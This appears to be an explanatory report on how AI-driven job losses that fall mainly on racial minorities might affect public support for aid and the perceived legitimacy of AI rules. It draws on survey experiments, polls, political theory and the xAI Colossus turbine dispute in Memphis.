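Workers who lose their jobs to AI may want retraining, cash or rules that slow automation. Governments seldom provide these without public support, which may be harder to win if the losses fall mainly on a minority. In the United States, people tend to support aid less when they think of the recipients as Black. The effect is usually a few percentage points, and it appears for welfare but not for unemployment insurance.

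### Why a small group's losses may get a weak response

If a minority makes up 12% of voters and AI displaces a tenth of its members, the displaced workers are 1.2% of the electorate, so a party can ignore them and still win unless other voters care about their losses. White Americans have less reason to care out of self-interest. In a June 2026 survey of 1,533 people in the American workforce, published by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, 12% of Black workers but only 4% of White workers said AI would replace their jobs.

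Organising also takes time and money. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people often leave campaigning to others because they benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they help. If 50 software firms evenly split a $20 million gain from a new rule, each gets $400,000 and can afford a lobbyist. If 100,000 clerks split the same gain, each gets $200, which may not cover a day's lost pay. Displaced workers also lose the workplace where they might have organised.

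Olson's theory also supports the opposite conclusion, that small groups with much at stake organise better than large ones. A clerk who could lose her whole salary has far more reason to campaign than a customer who saves a few dollars on insurance. Minority groups may also be able to organise through churches, civil rights organisations and unions. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers, many of them from largely Black union branches in the South, went on strike for three days, partly over automation. Their next contract restricted automated port equipment.

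The dockworkers could stop trade by refusing to work, but clerks who have already lost their jobs cannot strike. Small groups therefore have the most bargaining power before displacement, while employers still need them. Afterwards they depend more on the sympathy of other voters.

### Race and support for public aid

Research on this sympathy began with American welfare, meaning aid for poor families. *"Race Coding" and White Opposition to Welfare* (Gilens, 1996) used a national telephone survey and found that racial attitudes influenced White Americans' views of welfare more than anything else. White respondents judged comparable Black and White mothers on welfare similarly, but a low opinion of the Black mother went with stronger opposition to welfare than an equally low opinion of the White mother.

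Later experiments tested whether beliefs about welfare recipients cause opposition to welfare. In *Race and redistribution in the United States*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2026) randomly shifted these beliefs among 9,775 participants and found that people supported welfare less when they believed more recipients were Black. According to the economics site VoxEU, White respondents guessed that 38% of recipients were Black, but the true figure was about 21%.

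In an earlier version of the study, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) found that correcting this mistake made no significant difference to support. Just thinking about recipients' race lowered White support, which may have cancelled any gain from learning the true figure.

Race matters less to support for unemployment insurance, which workers qualify for through past employment, than to support for welfare. In *Can Incorrect Beliefs about the Racial Composition of Welfare and Unemployment Insurance*, Carpenter, Guzman and colleagues asked Americans in 2024 how many of every 100 recipients of one of the two programmes were Black, and how its benefits should change. For welfare, each additional Black recipient in a person's estimate was associated with a proposed benefit increase 0.4 percentage points smaller. At that rate, someone who guessed 49 would propose an increase about 8 points smaller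 than someone who guessed the true figure of 29. For unemployment insurance, the link was a quarter as strong and not statistically significant.

*Does Racial Animus Determine Redistributive Policy in the U.S.?* (2025) also reports that telling half the participants the true figures changed support for welfare but not for unemployment insurance. Participants considered unemployed people more deserving than welfare recipients and less to blame for their situation. Clerks who lose their jobs to AI resemble the unemployed more than the stereotype of a welfare recipient, so race may have less effect on support for helping them than on support for welfare.

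Research on trade gives a reason to doubt that the public would be as willing to help when the losers are a minority. In *Americans' views of trade aren't just about economics. They're also about race* (Good Authority, 2017), the political scientist Alexandra Guisinger describes an experiment with 850 Americans. Some read about a laid-off car parts worker called Cedric Washington, beside a photograph of Black men at a job fair. Others read the same story about Randy Snyder, beside a photograph of White men. Among White readers, 41% supported more trade protection and 36% opposed it after reading about Washington, compared with 45% and 29% after reading about Snyder. The worker's race seemed to matter even though he had held a union job and lost it through no fault of his own. But with perhaps 200 White readers for each version, chance could produce differences of this size.

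Evidence from Europe is also disputed. Matz Dahlberg, Karin Edmark and Heléne Lundqvist (2012) found that Swedes supported redistribution less after the government placed more refugees in their municipality, but other economists later argued that the result depended on how the three had selected their data.

### Three experiments during the pandemic

A crisis that threatens everyone might make voters more generous, regardless of who benefits. Ali, Beramendi and colleagues (2026), in *Race, redistribution, and partisanship*, tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic by surveying 2,700 people in six American states in October 2020. Participants read the national numbers of cases and deaths, then one of three randomly assigned sentences. These described the impact as differing between communities (the control group), falling disproportionately on Black and Hispanic communities, or falling disproportionately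 on poor communities.

The table shows how the second and third messages changed agreement with six policies, in percentage points, compared with the control group. The standard errors are about 2 points, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Policy | Race message, everyone | Poverty message, everyone | Race message, White people | Poverty message, White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
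| Low-cost universal health insurance | –2.8 | –4.1 | –1.8 | –4.7 |
| Free universal health insurance | –1.3 | –1.0 | –0.4 | –2.9 |
| Federal job guarantee | –1.1 | –2.4 | –0.4 | –4.4* |
| Extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits | –3.7 | –2.4 | –4.3 | –5.1* |
| Wealth tax | –4.7* | –1.4 | –3.4 | –3.2 |
| Higher income tax on high earners | –3.8 | –0.8 | –3.1 | –1.5 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise the results for all respondents, among whom the race message reduced support for the two taxes. The fall was about 8 points larger among Republicans than among other respondents, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

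Among White respondents, the poverty message lowered support by an average of 3.6 points across the six policies and the race message by 2.2, which weakens the racial explanation. White Americans may think of Black people when they read about poverty, or they may be less willing to pay for any group they don't belong to.

In December 2020, the researchers told some respondents the actual numbers of COVID-19 cases and deaths in their state, which did not measurably change their views. In March 2021, they showed 1,862 respondents state figures in which COVID-19 had hit Black people harder, figures in which it had hit White people harder, or overall totals. The figures in which Black people were hit harder reduced support for the wealth tax by 5.0 points and for the income tax by 5.8 points, while those in which White people were hit harder had no significant effect.

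This time the fall in support for the wealth tax came from people who were not Republicans. Republican support had already dropped by more than 10 points since October, while the presidency passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. To explain the change, Ali and colleagues built a model in which a voter can see the same policy either as general aid or as aid to minorities. In simplified notation, a racial message changes how much she likes the policy by:

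$$\Delta = \lambda\,(1 - c)\,(U_T - U_N)$$

Here $c$ is the probability she already gives to the policy being aid to minorities, and $\lambda$ is how far the message shifts her view. $U_T$ is how much she likes the policy if she sees it as aid to minorities, and $U_N$ is how much she likes it if she sees it as general aid. If $c$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the message produces 40% of the possible change. If $c$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, it produces 1%.

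In October 2020, a Republican president was offering generous relief, so Republican voters did not know their party's position and the message could influence them. By March they knew their party's position. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers designed the model to fit results they already had, several of which are only weakly significant.

### How people judge automation itself

Displaced workers might get more sympathy if the public saw automation as unjust. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), almost 3,000 Americans read a news-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workers. The control version gave no reason for the layoffs, and the automation version said machines would replace the workers.

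Blaming machines for the layoffs did not raise support for social programmes, for taxing and regulating firms, or for tariffs and immigration limits. Readers of the automation version considered the layoffs no more unfair than the control group did. In the control group, 36% said that firms are justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at lower cost, and the share was 4.2 points higher among readers of the automation version. These readers worried more about American workers in general, but no more about their own jobs.

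In the control group of Ladreit's experiment, about 75% already supported retraining and financial help for displaced workers, and 84% thought firms had a responsibility to help. The experiment shows only that people are no more willing to intervene when a machine causes the layoffs, not that they are indifferent. It also took place before ChatGPT appeared and described factory work.

Ladreit found that people who said they had previously lost a job to robots or foreign competition supported tariffs and immigration limits more than average when the article gave no cause. The difference disappeared when the article named machines as the cause. Some of the support that radical-right parties gain from automation may therefore depend on workers not knowing why they lost their jobs.

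People react somewhat more when a technology threatens work like their own, but mostly by favouring limits on the technology. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave people information on how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs. They expected readers to favour regulation, especially if their own type of job was at risk. The average effects were modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment in which workers watched a language model do a core task of their occupation. This affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

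Concern for other people can also increase support for help. In an online experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), British adults who used generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though they liked the technology more and did not become more afraid for their own jobs. Minority workers need this kind of support from a majority that does not feel threatened.

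### The missing experiment on race and AI job losses

No published experiment appears to have measured support for regulating AI among people told that AI job losses fall mainly on a racial or ethnic minority. How the public would react can only be inferred from research on welfare, trade and the pandemic.

That research suggests that support for tax-funded cash aid would fall by a few points. Support for unemployment insurance might barely change. The effect on regulation is harder to predict, because a rule that limits automation protects majority workers too and does not visibly transfer money to anyone.

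A fall of a few points in support would probably not turn a majority against help. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found strong general support for regulating AI in seven countries, and most people in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues wanted politicians to intervene on AI. But a 5-point fall would cancel most of the support that the pessimistic statement about job losses added. The larger risk for minority workers may be that politicians give their losses low priority, since voters can support a policy without caring much whether it passes.

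If the model of Ali and colleagues is right, voters may be unusually open to a racial interpretation of any aid now, while parties are still working out their positions on AI and jobs. Once the parties settle on positions, many voters will follow them regardless of who benefits from the aid.

### Help for everyone or for particular groups

Governments could help every displaced worker, direct help to those with the greatest need, or reserve help for particular ethnic groups. Part of the case for helping everyone is public support. In a survey reported by the news site Common Dreams, 84% of working-class American voters supported free training or education for all workers displaced by AI. Universal help would also reach White clerks with no savings, whom a race-based programme would exclude.

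The case for targeting is that equal payments may still leave Black workers with larger losses, because they have less wealth to fall back on and face discrimination when they look for new jobs. General programmes can also treat groups differently in practice. Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff (2023), in *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System*, found that Black claimants' benefits, relative to their previous pay, were 18% lower than White claimants'. Differences in state rules alone produced a gap of 8%, because states with larger Black populations tend to have stricter rules. The rest came from differences in work history.

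American law makes it very difficult for the government to base help on race. Courts require it to show that using race serves a compelling interest and is narrowly designed to achieve it. In 2021 Congress offered about $4 billion in debt relief to farmers from racial minorities. White farmers sued, judges blocked the payments, and in 2022 Congress replaced the scheme with aid for farmers in financial distress and farmers who had suffered discrimination. Help for members of recognised Native American tribes is legally safer, because courts treat tribal membership as a political status, not a racial one.

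European Union law gives governments more freedom. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans ethnic discrimination in work, training and social protection, but lets countries act to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. In similar cases about women, the EU's Court of Justice rejected automatic preference but accepted rules under which each candidate was considered individually. Governments that do not record ethnicity would struggle to identify who qualifies, so France directs extra help to poor neighbourhoods instead.

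Targeting by need can reach many minority workers without using race. Suppose a fund has $1 million for 100 displaced workers, of whom 70 are White and 30 are Black. Equal payments of $10,000 give Black workers 30% of the money. Now suppose the fund pays only workers with little savings, and 40% of the White workers and 70% of the Black workers qualify. Those 28 White and 21 Black workers receive about $20,400 each, which gives Black workers 43% of the money.

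A savings test hurts the programme politically because it makes it look more like welfare. Even race-neutral rules may not prevent a backlash. The United States introduced Food Stamps, which help poor people of any race buy food, in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Dissecting Racial Politicization*, Avenancio-León, Howard and Mullins (2026) found that fifty years later, white voters who were already adults when Food Stamps reached their county were still more likely to register and vote Republican than those who grew up with the programme.

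How politicians justify a programme may also matter. The newsletter Slow Boring describes an experiment by Micah English and Joshua Kalla on six race-neutral policies, including a higher minimum wage and student debt relief. Arguments about economic class were mildly persuasive. This result favours presenting help as support for workers, although doing so may leave racial gaps undiscussed.

Setting the same minimum rules for unemployment insurance in every state would have broad support and narrow the racial gap in benefits. It would still not help people whom AI keeps from getting a first job, because they have no work history to qualify with. The EU's fund for displaced workers covers job losses from automation, but a country can normally apply only after at least 200 redundancies, so it would not help people who were never hired either.

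## What uneven harm does to the legitimacy of AI rules

If AI costs one group more jobs than others and governments do little to help, members of that group may come to see the rules on AI as unfair. They may then stop trusting or obeying the authorities, whether or not the rules are fair. People can also support unjust rules, as many White voters in the American South did with racial segregation laws. Political theorists study what makes a rule deserve acceptance. Pollsters and social scientists study perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that rule-makers have the right to make the rules and should be obeyed.

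### When rules deserve acceptance

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people's ability to influence the decisions that bind them, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. It depends on whether officials work openly, answer for their decisions and listen to outside groups.

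Suppose a government drafts a rule requiring insurers to give six months' notice before replacing claims clerks with AI. The rule has input legitimacy if the clerks could vote for the lawmakers and present their case to them. It has throughput legitimacy if officials published their evidence and answered objections, and output legitimacy if it reduces hardship at a reasonable cost.

Uneven harm most directly weakens output legitimacy, but how much depends on whether results are judged by the national total or by what each group receives. Unequal results alone do not make a rule illegitimate. Few people would call a fuel tax illegitimate just because it costs rural drivers more than city dwellers. The objection is stronger if the same group loses repeatedly or if officials knew about the losses and ignored them. Scharpf thought that a majority vote legitimises a decision only where the outvoted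 minority can trust the majority to care about its welfare. The experiments on welfare and race give Black Americans some reason to doubt that the majority cares about theirs.

The all-affected principle sets a more demanding standard for participation, holding that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Many of the people AI may displace are not citizens and so usually cannot vote. They include many Latino men in California who work in jobs at high risk of automation.

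In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin examines the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until someone has made it, so the principle has to cover everyone it might affect. On almost any issue, that means nearly everyone in the world. A call-centre worker in Manila could claim a vote on American AI law, because that law influences which products her employer can buy.

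Some theorists avoid this result by giving a say only to people who must obey the rule, which would exclude the worker in Manila. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) instead proposed making people's influence proportional to their stake in the decision, which would help a small group with heavy losses. But someone has to measure the stakes, and the groups would argue about that too.

### Are good results with compensation enough?

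Others argue that participation matters much less than results. Suppose a rule that lets firms adopt AI quickly raises 99 people's incomes by $1,000 each and costs one clerk $40,000. If the 99 together pay her $45,000, she ends up $5,000 better off and each of them still gains about $545. Since nobody has lost anything, it's hard to see what she could complain about. Consultation would also take time, and well-organised interests often dominate it.

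One objection to relying on compensation is that governments often fail to pay it. The Kaldor–Hicks test, which economists use to judge policies, requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme retrained workers who had lost their jobs to imports. In July 2022 Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse, although imports continued. If voters are less willing to fund aid when they think of the recipients as Black, compensation may be least reliable for the groups that need it most.

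Another reply is that officials may get the amount wrong. If the clerk loses $40,000 but officials estimate her loss at $25,000 and pay her that, she is $15,000 worse off, while the official accounts show that everyone gained. The clerk knows things that officials may not, such as how long people like her take to find work. Giving her a say makes officials more likely to count her losses correctly.

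Money also can't replace a person's health or her standing in the community, and she may object to others deciding her future without asking her. This argument is weaker for an ordinary layoff, in which a clerk loses mostly pay. Guaranteed compensation would probably satisfy many displaced workers if they could challenge the amount. But a right to challenge it is itself a fair procedure, so results and compensation are not enough by themselves.

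### How harm could turn into distrust

Whether uneven harm would lower the perceived legitimacy of AI rules depends on a series of steps. AI harms a group, its members learn of the harm, they blame the people who make the rules, they stop trusting them, and then they resist or disengage. If few people get past any one step, the effect is small. As an invented example, suppose AI displaces 100 minority workers. If half of them learn that AI was the cause, 40% of those blame the rule-makers, half of those lose trust, and 30% of those protest or stop voting, only three of the 100 have reacted. The effect could also spread beyond the displaced workers, because people who kept their jobs may hear about the harm and get angry on others' behalf.

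It is still unclear whether AI has harmed minority workers more than others, and people can lose work to AI without knowing it. A graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether the employer hired someone else or bought software to do the job. It is even harder for workers to learn that their group has lost more than others, because few studies report results by race. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 American adults and found that 69% of White respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 60% of Hispanic and 54% of Black respondents. Yet in the Groundwork Collaborative survey, Black workers were three times as likely as White workers to say AI would replace their own jobs. These answers are compatible, since someone may expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys and still fear losing their own.

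Workers who know that AI took their jobs may blame the companies more than the government. In the CBS poll, 78% of respondents thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the figures for White, Black and Hispanic respondents were within three points of each other. In a survey reported in Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 43% said companies should be mainly responsible for AI safety, 28% said the government and 26% said an independent body. But safety is a different issue from jobs, and no published survey appears to have asked displaced minority workers whom they blame. Earlier generations of displaced workers often blamed trade and immigration.

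There is some evidence that harm reduces trust. Anelli and colleagues found that Europeans more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy, but they did not report results for minorities. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about the police and courts. He found that their views of the authorities depended more on being treated fairly than on getting the result they wanted. If the same is true of AI, job losses would damage trust most where people think officials ignored or misled them.

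Researchers have not tested whether displaced minority workers resist or disengage. The difference matters because a regulator who sees no protest may conclude that people are content, when some may have given up.

### Do minorities distrust AI rules more?

National polls do not show that American minorities distrust AI rules more than White Americans do. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 67% of American adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. They published these answers by party but not by race, though they did publish racial differences in how people expect AI to affect society and themselves over the next 20 years.

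| Group | AI bad for society | AI good for society | AI bad for them | AI good for them | Unsure about effect on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 15% | 33% | 21% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 26% | 20% | 27% |
| Asian | 24% | 30% | 20% | 41% | 10% |
| All adults | 40% | 16% | 31% | 23% | 19% |

Most of the remaining respondents expected good and bad effects equally. White adults were the most pessimistic on both questions, by 7 or 8 points over Black and Hispanic adults. That gap is larger than chance would normally produce, given the Pew Research Center's (2026) margins of error of 4.9 points for Black adults and 4.4 for Hispanic adults. Black adults were no more hopeful than White adults, but more of them were unsure, so their views may change as they learn more about AI.

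Asian adults were the only group with more optimists than pessimists. They are also the most exposed to AI that reads and writes, which suggests that exposure does not lead to distrust if people expect to gain.

The CBS poll comes closer to measuring trust in AI rules, because it asked whether government policy would make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. About 69% of White, 65% of Black and 59% of Hispanic respondents thought it would not. By CBS's formula, the margin of error is roughly 8 points for Black respondents and 7 for Hispanic respondents. The 4-point gap between Black and White respondents could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 10-point gap between Hispanic and White respondents is probably real. CBS did not publish a figure for Asian Americans.

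Black respondents were less distrustful than their party affiliations would predict. In the same poll, 80% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 47% of Republicans thought government policy would fail. If Black respondents were 60% Democrats, 30% independents and 10% Republicans, and answered like others with the same affiliation, about 76% would have thought so, 11 points more than actually did. These party shares are assumed, but any realistic mix gives a similar answer.

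These polls cover only the United States and measure what people expect the government to achieve. Someone can doubt that a regulator will do its job well and still think people should obey it.

### The turbines in South Memphis

National polls may miss distrust that begins in one place. One of the best-documented local disputes over AI is about pollution rather than jobs. In 2024 xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, built a data centre called Colossus in South Memphis, Tennessee, to train its chatbot, Grok. It brought in gas turbines to help power the site.

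*Musk Mucking Up Memphis*, an article in a University of North Carolina law publication, describes the neighbours as largely Black and low-income. They had long lived with other polluters. Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* reports that a year before the announcement, residents had celebrated the closure of a plant that had released the carcinogen ethylene oxide for decades. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and Memphis already had a failing grade for ozone from the American Lung Association.

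Local and state officials made the main decisions. The table relies mostly on *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center. The centre represents the civil rights organisation NAACP in the dispute, so the timeline is one side's account.

| Date | Decision | Who made it | What part residents had |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Build Colossus in South Memphis | xAI and local officials, after months of private talks | None |
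| July 2025 | Permit 15 turbines there | Shelby County Health Department | A hearing at which every commenter objected |
| July 2025 | Let "temporary" turbines run without permits in Southaven, Mississippi | Mississippi's environmental regulator | None; neighbours began complaining of noise in November |
| March 2026 | Permit 41 permanent turbines in Southaven | Mississippi's environmental regulator | One hearing at which nobody spoke in favour |

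Residents learned about Colossus from the news, according to Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable* (2026). xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, but aerial photographs taken for SELC that April showed 35. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running. Thermal images then showed that more than 30 were. In June the NAACP threatened to sue, and xAI removed the turbines that had no permit. The NAACP also appealed against the county's permit, but the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot.

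In August 2025 the city council offered something close to compensation by setting aside 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities nearest its facilities. According to a summary by illuminem, officials had promised $30 million a year in tax revenue, so those communities would receive about $7.5 million a year. This did not end the dispute. The council's decision came a month after the permit, and residents could not use the money to make xAI install pollution controls.

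A second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but most of its turbines are a few minutes away in Southaven, Mississippi. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* cites a Reuters analysis of who lives within five miles of the turbines. On the Mississippi side, about 46% of residents are Black, compared with 33% across the county. On the Tennessee side, about 94% are Black, compared with 52% across the county. The Tennessee residents, the more heavily Black group, have no standing in Mississippi's permit process, though the all-affected principle would give them a say.

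Many of the people affected are not Black. Southaven homeowners have complained of sleepless nights, and their mayor suggested they "consider selling" (CBS News, *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*, 2026).

It is less certain how much harm the turbines cause than who lives near them. Reuters calculated that 30 of the Southaven turbines could emit nearly 2,500 short tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 25 times the level at which federal law requires a permit. The estimate uses manufacturers' specifications and assumes the turbines run constantly at 80% of capacity. Asthma rates are above the county average in 27 of the 28 nearby census tracts, but that probably also reflects older pollution and poverty. SELC cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide in Memphis after xAI arrived.

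In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI in a federal court in Mississippi under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups sue polluters. The NAACP wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off power to the Colossus 2 data center would threaten AI innovation and national security (Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). By July, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at the site.

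The court refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's attempt to have the case thrown out. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" exempt from air permits, although Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that they were (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case can now go ahead, but this ruling does not order xAI to shut the turbines down.

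Most of the steps from harm to resistance are visible here. Residents lived near the pollution, campaigners documented it, and both blamed named officials and took action. But nobody appears to have measured trust before and after. The NAACP asked the courts to enforce a pollution law that it said regulators had ignored, so it was not rejecting the authority of the rules. Others felt powerless. Ervin Laws, who lives near the Southaven turbines, told Reuters that he could do nothing because Musk has "got more money than me".

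Workers who lose their jobs to AI would find it harder to respond in this way. Turbines are noisy, visible from the air and fixed in one place, and large ones legally require a permit. Laid-off clerks live all over the country, and many cannot prove that AI was the cause. American law generally gives them no hearing before an employer buys the software and no right to sue over the purchase. The Memphis dispute is therefore better evidence of how a minority community reacts to officials who exclude it than of how workers would react to displacement. It is also a single case that became well known because people resisted, so it is weak evidence of how often communities resist.

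### Is distrust of AI rules general?

Distrust of AI rules may be so widespread that uneven harm explains little of it. In Pew's survey, majorities of both parties lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. Between 2024, under Joe Biden, and February 2026, under Donald Trump, the share of Democrats without confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Harm to minority workers could not have caused such rapid swings in opposite directions. Confidence in companies also split along party lines, though the overall figure stayed at 59%.

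People in other countries seem to judge AI regulators in a similar way. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 other countries found that trust in a regulator is "closely tied to how people view them overall", according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. Strong distrust is not an inevitable response to AI, since about 55% trusted their own country to regulate it and 53% trusted the European Union, as reported in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

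By a rough calculation, uneven harm would have only a small effect on national distrust. Black and Hispanic adults make up about 28% of the CBS sample, so if uneven harm had raised distrust among them by 10 points, it would have raised the national figure by 2.8 points. Without that increase, Pew's 67% would be about 64%.

Many Americans who lack confidence in the government's AI rules evidently want stricter ones. In Verasight's survey of voters, 57% wanted significant regulation of AI and another 34% wanted some. Nearly two-thirds of Americans told the University of Pennsylvania that the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Weingarten (2026), in *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*.

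The case for general distrust is convincing for the country as a whole today, but weaker as a forecast, because large job losses from AI have not yet happened. It is weaker still for particular places. Pew's sample of 5,119 people has about one person for every 52,000 American adults. A neighbourhood with 5,000 adults would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of having anyone in the sample, so its residents could lose all trust in the authorities without noticeably changing the national figure.

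## Who gets a say when AI rules are written

People accept decisions more readily when officials have listened to them, so trust in AI rules may depend on who can influence the rules as well as who loses work. American minority organisations have gained some influence over AI law and have used it mainly against biased algorithms. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have won much less, except where a union bargained for them before the job losses.

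### Legislatures

Most immigrants without citizenship cannot vote for lawmakers. In the US Congress, a bill first goes to a committee, which can ignore it. It then needs a majority in both chambers, and usually the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The president can veto a bill that passes.

About a quarter of the members of the Congress elected in 2024 belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, compared with about two-fifths of the population. Senior staff, who do much of the drafting, were even less diverse. The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank that works on policy for Black Americans, found in 2020 that 3.1% of top staff in senators' personal offices were Black. The Supreme Court may also have made it harder for Black voters to elect their preferred candidates. In April 2026 it ruled 6 to 3 that Louisiana's creation of a second majority-Black congressional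 district was unconstitutional.

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act is the main federal bill on biased AI. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus (the group of Black members of Congress), reintroduced it in December 2025 (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2025, *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act*). Its three main provisions would ban companies from selling or using algorithms that discriminate by characteristics such as race or sex, require them to commission independent audits, and let people appeal an AI's decision to a human, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH (2025). States could still pass stricter laws (Whitford, 2025, *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*).

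The Senate sent the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to its commerce committee on the day Markey introduced it. Neither chamber has passed it. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

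On 1 December 2026, the NAACP, the National Urban League and six other civil rights groups sent the Democratic leaders a list of requests. Henderson (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Agenda* that they want a law against algorithmic bias, independent audits, a right for injured people to sue, and local control over where companies build data centres. They also want quarterly meetings with congressional leaders, which would give them regular access not tied to a particular bill. The requests Henderson lists include a study of how federal job cuts have affected Black workers, but nothing for people displaced by AI.

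Local politicians are more interested in displacement. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Of these officials, 76% supported retraining and 52% supported checking hiring software for bias, but 58% opposed a universal basic income. They are the officials closest to displaced workers, yet 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% did not expect to make any in the next few years.

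### Public consultations

When an American agency writes a binding rule, the law requires it to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it decides. When governments ask for ideas before they write a plan, they have no comparable duty to respond.

The European Commission held such a consultation in 2020, before it drafted the EU AI Act. It reported 1,215 responses, including 352 from companies and business associations and 160 from civil society, 22 of them from trade unions. *Lost in Translation* (2025) counts the responses to consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The table compares its figures for Australia and Colombia with those for the EU and for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 programme for AI policy.

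| Consultation | Responses | From individuals | From civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, before the AI Act | 1,215 | 33% | 13% |
| Australia | About 450 | 36% | 14% |
| Colombia | About 73 | 1% | 4% |
| US AI Action Plan | 10,068 | 93% | Not counted separately |

These counts do not include respondents' ethnicity, so the number who came from minorities is unknown. *Lost in Translation* argues that governments did little to attract a wide range of people and that officials largely ignored what citizens told them.

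The American response was large, but most of it had little policy content. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from a Washington think tank, found that about 95% of the individuals wrote about copyright, many of them on behalf of artists. More than 90% of individual submissions were very short and had no substantive proposal. Most of the policy ideas came from the 721 submissions by organisations. Advocacy groups tended to write about civil rights, while the companies that build the most advanced models tended to avoid the subject.

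Some organisations had asked for federal retraining for displaced workers, and the final plan directed the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining. The plan also directed the government's standards agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk, nearly the opposite of what civil rights groups wanted. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the administration went further on data centre permits than commenters had suggested. None of this proves that the comments caused these decisions, since the administration may already have wanted the same things.

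Research on ordinary rule-making gives a better idea of how much comments matter. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, review an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Other studies they review find that agencies respond to the content of comments but businesses have the most influence. Mass campaigns of near-identical letters have little measurable effect.

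Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI. They excluded 10,452 because the attachments were under two pages, and individuals had written four-fifths of these. Among the 2,664 comments left after further exclusions, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. A small civil rights organisation can therefore compete on the quality of its evidence, but a laid-off clerk who writes two paragraphs about her own case probably cannot, because regulators say they most value data and technical recommendations.

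### Lobbying

Lobbyists meet lawmakers and officials, suggest wording for bills and warn about the bills' effects. Anyone may lobby, but doing it well takes staff and money. American organisations must disclose what they spend on lobbying. OpenSecrets' *Big Tech poised to reap AI beneifts after supporting ballroom project* (2026) gives figures for both sides from January to September 2025.

| Organisation | Federal lobbying, first nine months of 2025 |
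|---|---|
| Meta | $19.8 million |
| Amazon | $14 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $12.3 million |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | About $1.7 million |
| NAACP Legal Defense Fund | $180,000 |

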